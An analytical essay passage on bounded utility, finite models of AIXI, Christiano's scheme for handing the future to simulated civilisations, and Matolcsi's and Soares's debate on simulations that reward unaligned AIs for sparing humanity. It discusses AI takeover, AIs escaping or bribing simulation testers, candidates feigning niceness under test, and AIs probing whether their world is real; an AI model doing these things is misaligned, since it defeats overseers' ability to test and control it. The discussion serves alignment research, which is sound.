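Suppose Ana would not give up one human life for any number of bananas, or one banana for any number of blueberries, and at most nine of each can exist. We can value a blueberry at 1, a banana at 10 and a life at 100. Nine bananas and nine blueberries are then worth 99, so one life still outweighs everything else. If at most M of each can exist, the values 1, M + 1 and (M + 1)² work in the same way. (The paper uses M² + 1 for the most valuable good, which is too low. With M = 9, a life would be worth 82 and nine bananas would be worth 90.)

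These numbers represent Ana's preferences correctly only when she is certain of the outcomes. A 5% chance of saving a life is worth 5, which is less than one banana, but if she thinks a life is infinitely better, she prefers the 5% chance. We could raise the value of a life, but then a smaller chance would cause the same problem, because no finite value is high enough for every probability.

Sandberg and Manheim therefore also need a smallest probability. They imagine Robert, who can have a dollar for certain or a 1 in 10^100 chance of $100 billion. If he took the gamble and won, a bank statement wouldn't convince him, because a forgery or an error would be far more likely than a win. Newspaper reports and the word of everyone he knows might not be enough either. Sandberg and Manheim think it would be absurd for him to choose an outcome he could never believe had happened.

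They suggest that the number of quantum states of the visible universe, about e^(10^123), limits the strength of any possible evidence. Probabilities below one in that number would then be too small to matter for decisions. Yudkowsky had noticed the same difficulty about evidence, but he took it as a reason to doubt the tiny probability, not to ignore the outcome.

The argument is less convincing for outcomes that nobody expects to observe. A total utilitarian cares about people she will never meet, and it isn't clear why she should care less about people whose existence nobody could ever confirm. The threshold is also far too low to change most of the choices discussed so far. The dying woman's last ticket had a chance of about 2 in 10^22, which is vastly more than one in e^(10^123).

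### Hibbard's finite models

Hibbard instead assumes a finite universe to make a computable version of AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal AI. AIXI considers every possible program as an explanation of what it observes. Some programs never stop, and no algorithm can identify all of them, so no computer can run AIXI exactly. Hibbard's agent considers only programs that have a fixed amount of memory and repeat each loop a set number of times. These programs can make random choices, but they always stop.

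The agent gives each program the weight it would have under the universal prior, 2^−n for n bits, multiplies this by the probability that the program would have produced everything observed so far, and adopts the program with the highest score. Suppose it has observed 1, 0, 1. One program gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 each time, so its chance of producing these observations is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Another program simply lists the three observations, so it produces them for certain. If the first takes 10 bits and the second 13, their scores are

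0.128/1,024 = 0.000125 and 1/8,192 ≈ 0.000122,

and the first narrowly wins.

The second program, which lists the observations, shows that the search for the best program must end. Any program longer than 13 bits has a weight below 1/8,192 and can't produce the observations with a probability above 1, so it can't beat the second program. The agent therefore needs to check only programs of 13 bits or fewer. The same proof works for any finite history, because some program can always list it.

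The search is still infeasible in practice. If listing a history takes n bits, the agent may have to check about 2^n programs. Even if each check took one operation, Lloyd's 10^120 operations would cover programs only up to just under 400 bits long, about the length of 50 characters of text. Hibbard acknowledges that real agents would need approximations.

Finite models also help with AIs that act only on logical proofs. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of logic that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An AI that upgrades itself only when it can prove that the new version is reliable would therefore have to accept a weaker logic with every upgrade. Hibbard argues that this problem doesn't arise for statements about a finite world, because one could in principle settle each statement by checking every case.

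The evidence that the universe is finite is weaker than Hibbard suggests. His *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* cites Lloyd for the claim that the universe is finite according to current physics, but Lloyd counted only what lies within our horizon, which could be part of an infinite universe. Hibbard's book adds that designers could choose a finite limit much higher than 10^124 bits.

Hibbard's design in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* keeps expected utility finite without relying on finite models. Utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the value of each later step by a further discount factor below 1. Total utility is therefore bounded, even in an infinite universe. If the factor is 0.99, for example, no future can be worth more than 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

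If utility is unbounded, considering only finite programs wouldn't keep expected utility finite, because there is no limit on how much memory a program can have. Adding a binary digit to the number that sets the memory size makes the program about one bit longer, which halves its weight and doubles the room for happy people. An agent that averaged over all such programs would face the St Petersburg game again, even though each program describes a finite world.

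Hibbard's agent avoids this average by using only its most probable model. That model can include chance events, so the agent can still take precautions against a 1% risk of fire. But it gives no weight to other models, even those that are almost as probable. In the example with 1, 0, 1, the agent would ignore the second program, although its score was only about 2% lower.

### Testing an AI in simulation

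Designers can use an agent's computable model of the world to test other AIs. In Hibbard's proposal, one agent learns the model by observing the world without acting on it. A proposed AI then acts inside the model until a fixed end time. Afterwards, people explore the results on an interactive map, much as meteorologists explore a simulated storm, and calculate statistics such as people's future health and wealth. The simulation is meant to show what kind of world the AI would try to create, so it doesn't have to predict the future accurately.

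Hibbard adds two precautions. The AI's goals concern only the simulated world, so it has no reason of its own to escape. Nobody looks at the simulation until it has finished, so the AI can't bribe the testers to change the simulation by offering to work for them outside it. He thinks the greatest remaining risk is that testers will be tempted to release the AI to serve their own interests.

A finite simulation can show how an AI behaves only in the situations it includes. An AI with unbounded utility might behave sensibly in a world that can't hold more than 10^124 bits. If it later considered a wider range of possible worlds, it might devote all its resources to a tiny chance that physics allows more bits. Hibbard accepts that the laws of physics aren't settled and that even an advanced AI might never settle them. The tests would be more informative if they included some worlds in which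 the supposed limit turns out to be wrong.

### Why the limit has to be certain

Suppose an agent is certain that the universe is finite but doesn't know how large it is. For every positive whole number n, she gives a probability of 1/2^n to a universe in which her choice decides whether 2^n people live. The expected number of lives at stake is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

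Every universe she considers is finite, but the expectation is infinite. Michael Dickens makes this kind of objection to Sandberg and Manheim, according to a comment in *The upper limit of value*. To avoid an infinite expectation, she needs to name a maximum size and be certain that the universe isn't larger. For example, if she is certain that no more than 10^124 lives can be at stake, the sum comes to about 413.

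In the St Petersburg game, a slight doubt about the bank's limit makes the expectation infinite again, and a doubt about whether physics rules out infinite value does the same. The commenter puts the chance that we are wrong about physics being finite at more than 0.1%, which is much too high to dismiss as Pascal's mugging.

Sandberg and Manheim accept that the chance is above zero, but think it is very small. They argue that new theories have tended to add limits, as relativity did with the speed of light and quantum mechanics with what we can know about small particles. This is a good reason to expect limits in future physics too, but it doesn't make them certain.

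Their remaining defence is that we don't have to maximize expected value when everything depends on a single question about physics. Someone choosing between $100 and a 60% chance of $200 has more reason to gamble if she expects many similar offers, because her wins and losses will average out. A bet on the laws of physics can't average out this way because the laws are fixed, and nobody can hedge the bet.

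This removes two common arguments for maximizing expected value, but the theory doesn't depend on them. Its axioms also apply to one-off choices, and the woman on her deathbed faced a problem even though she had only one life to gamble with. If Sandberg and Manheim reject expected value for this question, they must accept one of the unwelcome consequences that Beckstead and Thomas identified, such as timidity.

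### A very high ceiling

Even if we were certain that value has an upper limit, the limit might be too high to prevent long shots from dominating. If at most 10^120 units of value could exist, a 1 in 10^60 chance of achieving them all has an expected value of 10^60 units, far more than anything we could normally be sure of achieving. A limit based on one galaxy has the same problem. Sandberg and Manheim put the Milky Way's capacity at 4 × 10^40 people, so a 1 in 10^30 chance of filling it with happy people would be worth 40 billion lives, several times the number of people alive today.

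A ceiling of 10^120 helps against some muggers. Suppose that describing the stranger's powers takes a million bits, so that the universal prior gives his story a weight of about 1 in 10^301,030. He can name any number of people, but the agent counts at most 10^120 of them, so the threat is worth practically nothing. Under this ceiling, a threat is worth less than one life once its probability falls below 1 in 10^120, which happens when its description takes more than about 400 bits.

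This works only if value is limited by the amount of matter or computation. Sandberg and Manheim also calculate that the volume of the Milky Way could store at most 10^134 bits, enough for a number with 3 × 10^133 digits. If a single state of the world could have a value that high, a weight of 1 in 10^301,030 would remove only about 301,030 of those digits. They doubt that any plausible kind of value consists of storing large numbers, though they allow that a misaligned AI might fill the galaxy with the largest number it could record as its own score.

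A short formula in Knuth's arrow notation can also express a much larger number. Sandberg and Manheim reply that a system with 10^134 bits can't represent such numbers without losing the ability to represent some smaller ones, so it couldn't always tell which of two outcomes was better. But an agent doesn't need to represent every number to care about a few enormous ones. The more modest ceiling therefore depends on a claim about physics and a claim about value, such as that value grows in proportion to the number of lives.

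### Is it dogmatic to rule out infinity?

Anyone who gives an infinite universe a probability of zero can never revise it by the usual rules of probability, whatever the evidence. This seems dogmatic when cosmologists take the possibility seriously. Tomasik argues that if we accept infinite physics as a real possibility, we should act as if it were true, because our choices would then matter infinitely more. He adds that this may not change what we should do, since every act has some chance of making an infinite difference.

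Finitists can reasonably reply that the evidence does not prove that anything is infinite. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that all the scientific data ever collected amount to a finite set of bits, which some computable model can always reproduce. Physicists' use of infinity in their equations is also weak evidence. The philosopher Penelope Maddy notes that they treat the ocean as infinitely deep when they study waves, without concluding that it is.

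Some finitists also deny that the hypothesis makes sense. Tomasik imagines Max, an ordinary mathematician, telling Ursula that she should act as if he were right about infinity, because her choices would then matter infinitely more. Ursula replies that "infinity" is gibberish to her, and that he might as well say that squibberslop exists and is even more important than infinity. Tomasik concludes that the two sides share too little common ground to settle such a dispute rigorously.

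Ursula isn't being dogmatic if she declines to give a probability to a claim she finds meaningless. But most finitists reject only completed infinities and accept that every number has a larger one after it. The series of ever larger finite universes therefore still makes sense to them and still gives them an infinite expectation. Ursula avoids this because she is an ultrafinitist and rejects even the idea of numbers that go on without end, but she would have to explain why sizes beyond some point make no sense.

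A comment on *On infinite ethics* suggests treating infinities only as "idealized limits" of finite processes. This works well when the finite results settle on a single value, but here the result depends entirely on where the agent stops. If she considers only the first ten universes in the series, she expects to decide the fate of 10 people, and if she considers the first thousand, she expects to decide the fate of 1,000.

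The charge of dogmatism is more serious for someone who is certain of a particular ceiling than for someone who is certain only that the universe is finite. Whatever a finitist observes, some finite universe can explain it, so rejecting infinity doesn't force her to ignore evidence. But if she were certain that the world can't hold more than 10^124 bits, she would have to reject any equations implying that it can hold far more, like the dark energy equations in Yudkowsky's example, even if they fit all the data and predicted new observations well.

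## Handing the future to a simulated civilisation

A very large universe, even a finite one, could contain many civilizations that face the same decision about AI. In a 2018 blog post, Paul Christiano used this possibility to argue that humanity might do well to hand the future to beings with quite different values. He called the scheme implausible, and even insane, but offered it to show that such a choice could make sense at all.

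Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. A competent aligned AI easily meets this standard, because people who put it in charge don't really give up control. The scheme is meant to show that some unaligned AIs meet it too.

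### Musical chairs

The simulators simulate Earth, restarting the simulation until evolution produces an intelligent species with a civilization. When that civilization is slightly less advanced than their own, they show it the real world and hand over control. The simulated people are the AI in this scheme. Their values come from their own history, and nobody has trained them to want what the simulators want.

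Running on computers would give these people some advantages over us. They might think a thousand times faster than us, an ecological disaster wouldn't threaten them, and they wouldn't be much slower than any AI they built. Christiano compares their position to the one we would be in if we had learned to upload our brains.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours soon afterwards, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he described the result as a game of musical chairs. The analogy assumes a universe so big that it contains many copies of our solar system, with evolution going a little differently in each. If every civilization follows the scheme, each gives up its own planet, and civilizations like it take over planets elsewhere.

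Suppose there are 1,000 civilizations, 100 for each of ten sets of values. If they all take the 10% gamble, about 90 worlds end up governed by each set of values. If they all follow the scheme instead, and simulated evolution produces each set equally often, the number is about 100. Every civilization should therefore prefer the scheme by its own values, even though most of them hand their planet to a civilization with different values.

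### Testing the successors

Some civilisations won't follow the scheme. Christiano calls a civilisation nice if it would give control to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction, and mean if it wouldn't. Without a test, nice civilisations would give away their planets while mean ones kept theirs and gained new ones. He therefore proposes that the simulators study each candidate and release only the nice ones.

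Suppose 500 of the 1,000 civilizations are nice, and the mean ones all take the 10% gamble.

| | Worlds run by nice civilizations | Worlds run by mean civilizations | Worlds lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gambles | 450 | 450 | 100 |
| Nice ones release any candidate | 250 | 700 | 50 |
| Nice ones release only nice candidates | 500 | 450 | 50 |

The test doesn't have to be perfect. If nice civilizations consider a world run by a mean one worthless, the scheme beats the gamble as long as the test wrongly passes fewer than one in nine mean candidates. But if only a tenth of all civilizations are nice, the test must wrongly pass fewer than one in 81 mean candidates, and the simulators would have to run about ten candidates for each one they released.

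### Why the universe must be large but not infinite

The table assumes that the nice civilizations in effect decide together. If our choice had no connection with anyone else's, handing over our planet would give some nice aliens a world and bring people like us nothing in return. The gain depends on correlated choice, meaning that the reasoning that leads us to hand over control has to lead similar civilizations to do so too, so that some of them release people like us.

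Christiano appeals to updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy she would have chosen before learning who she is. Someone who knew she would belong to a nice civilization, but not which one, would choose the scheme because 500 worlds are better than 450.

This argument doesn't require infinite or unbounded utility. It works with a thousand worlds, each worth at most one unit. An infinite universe would make the comparison harder, because both totals, 450 and 500, would become infinite. In the comments on his post, Christiano says that under literal total utilitarianism only infinite worlds matter, and preferences over them are undefined. He finds the theory unappealing and gives it little weight.

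One commenter distinguished two kinds of good successor. A directly good successor uses our part of the universe in ways that are good by our values. An indirectly good successor may do nothing we value here, but our policy of handing control to it leads others to give control to an aligned AI elsewhere. Christiano accepted the distinction and was weakly inclined to care more about the second kind, though he thought the line between them was blurry.

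The blurriness matters because we can easily count the same reason twice. Christiano feels that the golden rule applies to aliens, much as it applies to people in other countries who can't repay our help. That feeling could mean that aliens' flourishing is valuable in itself, or that being kind to them is a good policy because others will then be kind to us. Someone who takes the feeling as full evidence for both will be too generous. Christiano replied that the feeling would be weaker evidence about our values if decision theory turned out to explain it, though he might accept some double counting.

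### If we are the simulated ones

Christiano thinks a similar argument should persuade even a causal decision theorist, who ignores such correlations. She can't tell whether her civilization is the original or a candidate in someone else's test. If it is a candidate, choosing to hand over control causes the simulators to release her people.

Suppose a future with an aligned AI is worth 1 to her and extinction is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 0.9. She thinks the successor is equally likely to be as good as an aligned AI or worthless, so it is worth 0.5. If she were sure that her world was the original, she should gamble.

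Now let p be the probability that she is in a test. If she is, handing over control wins her people the outside world, worth 1, while gambling means that they never get out, which we can count as 0. Her options are then worth:

- Hand over control: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5
- Gamble: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 0.9

These are equal when p is about 29%, and above that she should hand over control. The threshold would be about 47% if the successor were certain to be worthless to her, and 9% if it were worth 0.8.

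The value of p is hard to estimate. If every original civilization ran ten candidates in full detail up to the point of decision, ten in every eleven civilizations would be in a test, but p is zero if no civilization ever runs the scheme. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that our civilization won't run it, because we can't draw a civilization from exactly the same distribution that produced ours. Anyone who expects other civilizations to face the same obstacle should keep p low.

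An inexact copy of our history might be close enough. Christiano has a weak intuition that a successor's moral value wouldn't change much if its planets were 10% smaller, or if the simulators steered chance events to favour life. But he thinks the argument about being in a test is more sensitive to such details than the appeal to the golden rule.

### Can one civilization predict another?

A perfect simulation has to use less computing power than the simulator has. Suppose we can perform 10^40 operations, and checking a candidate means running everything it does, including its simulations of its own candidates. Then the candidate must use fewer than 10^40 operations, and its candidates fewer still. A civilization could hand control only to one that computes less than it does, so two equal civilizations could never swap places.

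Christiano answers that the simulators could stop the simulation early and guess the rest. He thinks they could predict what the modern human world would do without simulating more than 100,000 people, by studying how individuals and groups make the relevant decisions. They could also fake the results of the candidate's own experiments. Simulating a person who believes she has seen the output of an enormous computation takes about as much computing power as simulating anyone else.

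The commenter who raised the problem objected that even before AIs do most of a civilization's thinking, its people would be running simulations of their own and reacting to the results. Simulating them right up to the handover would therefore mean reproducing all that computation. Instead, the simulators would have to predict how aliens behave in a situation the simulators can't reproduce. We know little about how alien societies would evolve, so this might be about as hard as aligning an AI.

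Christiano replied that anyone who can rerun evolution also has the resources to test the aliens under a huge range of conditions, and could recruit some of them to explain how their society makes decisions. This seems a good answer to ordinary ignorance about the aliens, but it is weaker against deception. A mean civilization that suspects a test can hand over control inside the simulation even though it would have kept control outside. The test works best on civilizations that don't suspect it, but the argument for causal decision theorists motivates only those that do. Christiano acknowledges that this argument depends on how well simulators can judge intentions and on whether a civilization can appear nice and later defect.

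Defining "nice" is also difficult because the definition refers to itself. Releasing a civilization that would give control to any candidate at all amounts to picking a civilization at random, so we want a nice civilization to be one that releases only nice civilizations. Christiano's rule is to release a candidate with a probability equal to our estimate of the chance that it would follow the same rule. The commenter thought that making this precise was possible but would take some formal machinery. Christiano thought we could recognize the behaviour even without a formal definition.

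The same commenter suggested looking for a group of civilizations that are easy to recognize, have some chance of solving alignment themselves, and otherwise mostly pass control to one another. For example, suppose each member solves alignment half the time and otherwise picks a successor, which is another member 95% of the time. If V is the chance that some member eventually succeeds, and we count outsiders as failures, then

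V = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 × V,

which gives about 95%. If members recognize one another only 80% of the time, V falls to 83%, which is still much better than the 50% chance each would have alone. So the group can tolerate some mistakes, provided that membership really is easy to detect.

### Suffering in the simulations

Rerunning evolution also means rerunning the lives of animals, and if simulated animals can feel, many of them will suffer. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) points out that almost every sentient being is a wild animal, and that most people have never thought about how much wild animals suffer.

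Suppose one simulated Earth in 1,000 produces a civilization, and half of those civilizations are nice. Getting one nice successor would take simulating about 2,000 complete histories of animal life. The 500 nice civilizations in the earlier table would run a million such histories to gain 50 worlds, or 20,000 per world. Correlated choice multiplies the number of histories along with the benefit, because our decision to run the simulations is also evidence that others run them.

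A flourishing future across many galaxies might outweigh this suffering, but someone who gives priority to preventing suffering could reasonably reject that tradeoff. Shortcuts that skip most of evolution would reduce the suffering. The simulators would still have to decide what to do with the civilizations that failed the test, and switching one off could kill billions of people.

### Keeping options open

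Christiano thinks we should strongly prefer an aligned AI even if we knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. People with an aligned AI could take time to work out what they want and still hand over control later, whereas handing it over now would probably be irreversible. He therefore treats good successors as a backup in case alignment proves too difficult. In 2018 he guessed, very tentatively, that they could recover about 25% of the expected value we would lose by building unaligned AI, though he said further thought could move this to 0% or above 90%.

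He also warns against confusing an AI's welfare with the value of what it would do. We might owe a conscious AI decent treatment and still be wrong to give it the universe. The confusion could be harmful, because developers can train AIs to seem sympathetic whatever their goals are.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that unaligned AIs may have moral value on total utilitarian grounds, which weakens the case for delaying AI. Christiano's comments suggest the reply that an AI's preferences affect the future far more than its own experiences do. If it doesn't care about creating good lives, any it creates will be by-products, and there will probably be far fewer of them than if it had been trying.

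More recent work on successors concerns AIs that people train rather than civilizations that evolve in simulations. Bentham's Bulldog argues that we should eventually let AIs make most important decisions, provided that they revise their values in response to moral arguments. They should first be aligned, good at philosophy, far more intelligent than people, consistent in their preferences and unwilling to lock in their current values. They should also have done well with lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company. The philosopher Will MacAskill, interviewed by Robert Wiblin, also considers the character of AIs important and neglected, but would rather give them prosocial drives than have them promote a particular moral view.

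Bentham's Bulldog expects human values to drift whether or not we hand over control, and doubts that people would act on good moral arguments even if an AI supplied them. This seriously challenges Christiano's preference for waiting, because the option to reflect is worth little if nobody uses it. But AIs that keep revising their values don't give people a way to overrule them. It would also be hard to check that they were good enough at philosophy. The essay suggests benchmarks and surveys of professional philosophers, but also says that philosophers disagree about the questions that matter most.

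Bentham's Bulldog guesses that wise AIs could probably achieve the best future if there are objective moral truths, and that a future without a handover would have less than 1% of that future's value. On that estimate, a handover with a 2% chance of achieving the best future would be better than none, even if it were worthless otherwise. Bentham's Bulldog still wants to wait until we are sure that the AIs are aligned, unless the alternative is worse. Waiting makes sense on these numbers if it greatly improves the odds of success and doesn't rule out a later handover.

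## Simulations as a reward for AIs that spare humanity

Christiano's simulators test civilizations and hand the future to the ones that pass. An older idea is to test AIs instead, and to require much less of them. Civilizations that succeed in building aligned AI would simulate worlds where an unaligned AI took over, and reward the simulated AIs that left people alive. An AI that took over the real world couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to spare the people there.

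### Dr. Evil and the coin toss

In a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, a villain called Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Earth's defenders tell him that they have made a perfect duplicate of him in a perfect replica of his base, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the duplicate, so Elga argues that he should surrender, though Elga wasn't entirely comfortable with this conclusion.

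Rolf Nelson applied similar reasoning to AI in a series of online posts in 2007. Suppose Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. One of them would succeed and the other would build an unfriendly AI by mistake, but nobody knows which. They toss a coin to decide who goes ahead. Before the toss, they promise that if they get a friendly AI, it will also create the unfriendly AI and show it exactly what it would have seen if the coin had landed the other way. The friendly AI will cut off the unfriendly AI's reward unless the unfriendly AI treats people well.

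The unfriendly AI therefore sees the same things whoever wins the toss. Nelson gives it a reward of 1 for taking over the real world with no regard for people, and 0.999 for taking over but leaving them reasonably free. If q is the probability that it is in the simulation, its options are worth:

- Ignore people: (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0
- Leave them free: 0.999

Leaving people free is better if q is above 0.001. Nelson's AI is a version of AIXI, which gives more weight to shorter programs. A factor of 0.001 corresponds to about ten bits, so the AI should leave people free unless the simulation takes at least ten bits more to describe than the real world.

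Nelson thought the chance of this working was small but not negligible. The AI might destroy the world before it considered the argument, for example, or its builders might have programmed it to assume that its world is real.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later mentioned the idea briefly under the name "anthropic capture". *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) develops it into a detailed proposal that uses rewards instead of threats.

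### Ten planets for one

In Matolcsi's proposal, our descendants build aligned AI, settle a large part of the universe, and use some of it to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does.

To earn the reward, the AI has to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival but otherwise leave people alone. It must then change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes much more intelligent or tries to find out whether its world is real. The simulators then give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that fails the test gets at most a server to run on.

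The timing matters because an AI in the real world would probably work out eventually that it wasn't in a simulation. The further it spread through space, the less plausible it would be that anyone was simulating so much. But by the time it worked this out, it could no longer harm the people on Earth.

Suppose the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and its utility is proportional to the number of planets it controls. If it is in the real world, sparing the Earth costs it one planet. If it is in a simulation, sparing the simulated Earth gains it ten. It should spare the Earth if

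10q > 1 − q,

which means that q has to be above 1/11, or about 9%.

An AI that spares humanity may give up much more than one planet. An AI that didn't care about people could turn the whole Earth into a factory for spacecraft and leave sooner, and any delay lets some galaxies move out of reach. Using an estimate by Toby Ord, Matolcsi puts this loss at one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe per year of delay. Competition with expanding alien civilizations could raise it, but the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, so the loss should be at most one part in 100 million per year.

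The simulators would then have to pay more than ten planets. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who discussed the proposal with Matolcsi, compares a cost below one part in 100 million with a payment of one part in a million. If humanity succeeds in as many worlds as it fails, sparing people leaves the AI with more than

1 + 0.000001 − 0.00000001

universes in expectation, instead of 1. The payment is 100 times the cost, so the AI would still break even if there were only one successful world for every 100 failures.

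The number of simulations doesn't affect this calculation. Suppose there is one successful world for each failed one, and each successful world sets aside ten million planets. It could run one simulation and give that AI all ten million, or run a million simulations and give the AI ten planets in each. In the first case, the AI has equal chances of gaining ten million planets and losing one. In the second, it almost certainly gains ten and has about a one-in-a-million chance of losing one. Either way, its expected gain is ten million times its expected loss. Matolcsi would still run many simulations, because a newly built AI may not perfectly maximize expected utility, and it may take the possibility of being in a simulation more seriously if that is probable.

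Simulated people might suffer when an AI takes over their world. Matolcsi would prefer to replace them with actors or with figures that have no experiences, and otherwise to give them an afterlife good enough that they end up glad to have existed. The AI may also be conscious, so it too should end up glad that the simulators created it. These rules give away information, because if nobody would simulate an AI that is always miserable, such an AI can infer that its world is real.

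### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued two years earlier that sophisticated decision theory wouldn't lead an unaligned AI to treat us well. Such an AI cooperates only when doing so furthers its goals, not out of friendliness to others who reason in the same way.

Several of his objections concern plans in which humanity asks for more than Matolcsi proposes. Suppose we ask the AI for half the universe, and promise to use that half to run simulations and give the AI 1% of the universe in return. The AI does better by keeping everything than by keeping half and getting back 1%, for a total of 51%. Matolcsi asks for one planet and offers in return resources the AI never controlled, from other worlds where humanity built aligned AI.

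Soares also thinks an AI could tell when it had reached the real world. It could look for problems that only vast computing power can solve, or check whether a stock market reacts to its trades as a market full of real people would. This objection is strong against simulations that people could run today, but much weaker against those run by a civilization with the resources of many galaxies, which could also interfere with the AI's senses and calculations. Matolcsi suggests that, in the worst case, the simulators could let life evolve on a real planet under a fake sky.

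Another objection is that simulators might reward an AI for almost anything, such as pursuing its own goals or making corkscrews, so an AI has no particular reason to expect a reward for kindness to humans. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of a species like ours have an unusually good reason to simulate this moment in history. He also hopes that an AI will read his post and take it as evidence that people like us would reward AIs that spare humanity.

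Soares also argues that a good decision theory ignores threats, because giving in attracts more of them. Elga's and Nelson's cases involve threats. Matolcsi tries to avoid making a threat by ensuring that most AIs would be glad the simulations exist, even if they fail the test. But Soares thinks the proposal would still be a threat if the AI cares only about its own experiences and the simulators try to influence it by creating a huge number of copies of it that get less than they want.

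The promise may also be hard to keep. People who have survived the arrival of advanced AI will no longer fear for their families, and may see no reason to give up planets for worlds that are already lost. One commenter compared Matolcsi's commitment to a child's promise to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money that way, but he weakened his own pledge so that it applies only if no serious new objection turns up. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the simulators will keep their promise, they have to offer twice as much.

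### The measure objection

The most technical part of the dispute is about how much weight the successful worlds have. It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps splitting into branches that each have a certain measure. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success may think that nearly all the branches that start from today turn out the same way, but not know which way, rather than think that we succeed in 20% of them.

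Suppose we are on course to fail, and only 75 lucky quantum coin flips in a row could save us. The branches that survive have 1/2^75 of the total measure, or about one part in 4 × 10^22. Soares calculates that the survivors would struggle to secure even a single star for the failed branches, even if they gave the AIs everything they had in exchange.

Matolcsi responds that the reward could come from any civilization similar enough to ours to have the same idea, including ones that split off 200 years ago, and not just from branches that split off today. Greenblatt adds that a different quantum event about 35 years ago could have prevented Soares's birth. If Soares's work reduces the risk by even one part in 10 billion, a few coin flips can change the odds by that much, which is far more than 1/2^75.

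Greenblatt accepts that a success rate of one in 10 billion would still make the trade difficult. The successful branches would have enough resources to buy a planet for each failed one, but not to compensate for a year's delay, which could take up to 100 times everything they own. Soares said he gave 1/2^75 as the point at which the successful branches could no longer buy a star, not as an estimate of our chances. He agreed that the odds are better from a starting point several decades earlier, but the survivors would then have many more failed worlds to rescue and would feel less attached to ours.

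Soares's other argument was that the simulators can't know which AIs to simulate. Suppose their best guess is spread evenly over 2^N possible AIs. Any particular real AI then has only about a 1/2^N chance of being the one they pick, so it should be almost certain that it isn't in a simulation unless they run about 2^N of them. If N is 100, they would need about 10^30 simulations and, at ten planets each, 10^31 planets, which is more than a civilization would have even if it owned every planet within reach.

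Matolcsi replied that the AI has the same difficulty predicting what the real world would be like. Suppose half of all civilizations build aligned AI, and each of these runs two simulations of a takeover. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so before the AI looks at any details, its chance of being in a simulation is 2/3.

Next it learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and so on, until it has ruled out all but one of the 2^N possibilities. A real world had a 1/2^N chance of matching these details, but so did each simulation. The chance of a simulation is therefore still

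(2 × 1/2^N) / (2 × 1/2^N + 1 × 1/2^N) = 2/3.

N cancels out. The objection works only if the AI knows better than the simulators what real worlds are like, which is unlikely if the AI is newly built and the simulators' civilization has studied the question for millions of years.

Another commenter objected that a program that locates a simulated AI must be longer than one that locates a real AI, because it must first find the simulators and then the simulation they are running. Matolcsi thought the two programs would be about equally long, since each has to specify a branch, a planet and a time.

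While working out the terms of a bet with Matolcsi on who was right, Soares conceded that his argument about the simulators' uncertainty was wrong. The simulators could even avoid guessing by finding real aliens who were about to build an unaligned AI and testing that AI.

Soares still thinks the simulations are unnecessary. Aliens who meet an AI that has destroyed its makers could offer it a star in exchange for a stored copy of those makers. If AIs expect such offers, they have a reason to keep copies. Soares calls this "sale to local aliens" and expects the results to be strange, because the buyers might want us for purposes of their own. He accepts, though, that a non-negligible share of the buyers might be honouring something like Matolcsi's bargain.

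### An insurance pool

Greenblatt describes the bargain as insurance that civilizations take out before they know how competent they are. Suppose three inhabited planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. Without a deal, each population has a 50% chance of dying. If every planet that keeps control rewards the AIs on the others for sparing their people, a population dies only if all three planets lose control, a 1/8 chance.

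Soares replies that failures aren't independent, because alignment may be about equally hard everywhere. A competent civilization could also work out that it never needed the insurance. He compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour who asks healthy people to join his insurance pool.

Greenblatt thinks the pool would work even with a strong correlation. In the worst cases, he expects more than 0.1% of civilizations that look about as competent as ours to survive. If saving each of the others takes one part in 100 million of a civilization's resources, each survivor would have to contribute about 1/100,000 of its own, which it could spare. But survivors would have to keep contributing after learning that they were competent, as an updateless agent would. Soares accepts that some civilizations will use resources to save others with histories close to their own, but doubts that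 we would be among those saved.

### How large the universe has to be

A finite universe is enough for the bargain if some civilizations in it build aligned AI, others don't, and the successful ones have resources to spare. Greenblatt thinks the bargain could work even if only one civilization ever exists, because an updateless AI would also take into account worlds that might have existed. An AI that cares only about the actual world would have a reason to accept only if there were some chance that simulators actually exist.

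In an infinite universe, there could be infinitely many real takeovers and infinitely many simulated ones, so the AI can't get a probability by counting them and needs a measure to weight them instead. Matolcsi acknowledges this in a footnote and hopes that a planet under a fake sky would have no less measure than the Earth. That seems reasonable, but it is less certain that the same holds for ordinary computer simulations. If a measure gave each simulation a millionth of the weight of a real world, the simulators would have to run a million times as many or offer a million times the reward.

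Matolcsi also suggests simulating universes much smaller than ours. An AI in our world might then suspect that the universe outside is far larger than the one it can see, and that a tiny share of it would be worth more than everything here. Simulators in a large universe would then have to give up less for the bargain. But Matolcsi doesn't know how to reason about the case where there could always be a larger universe outside.

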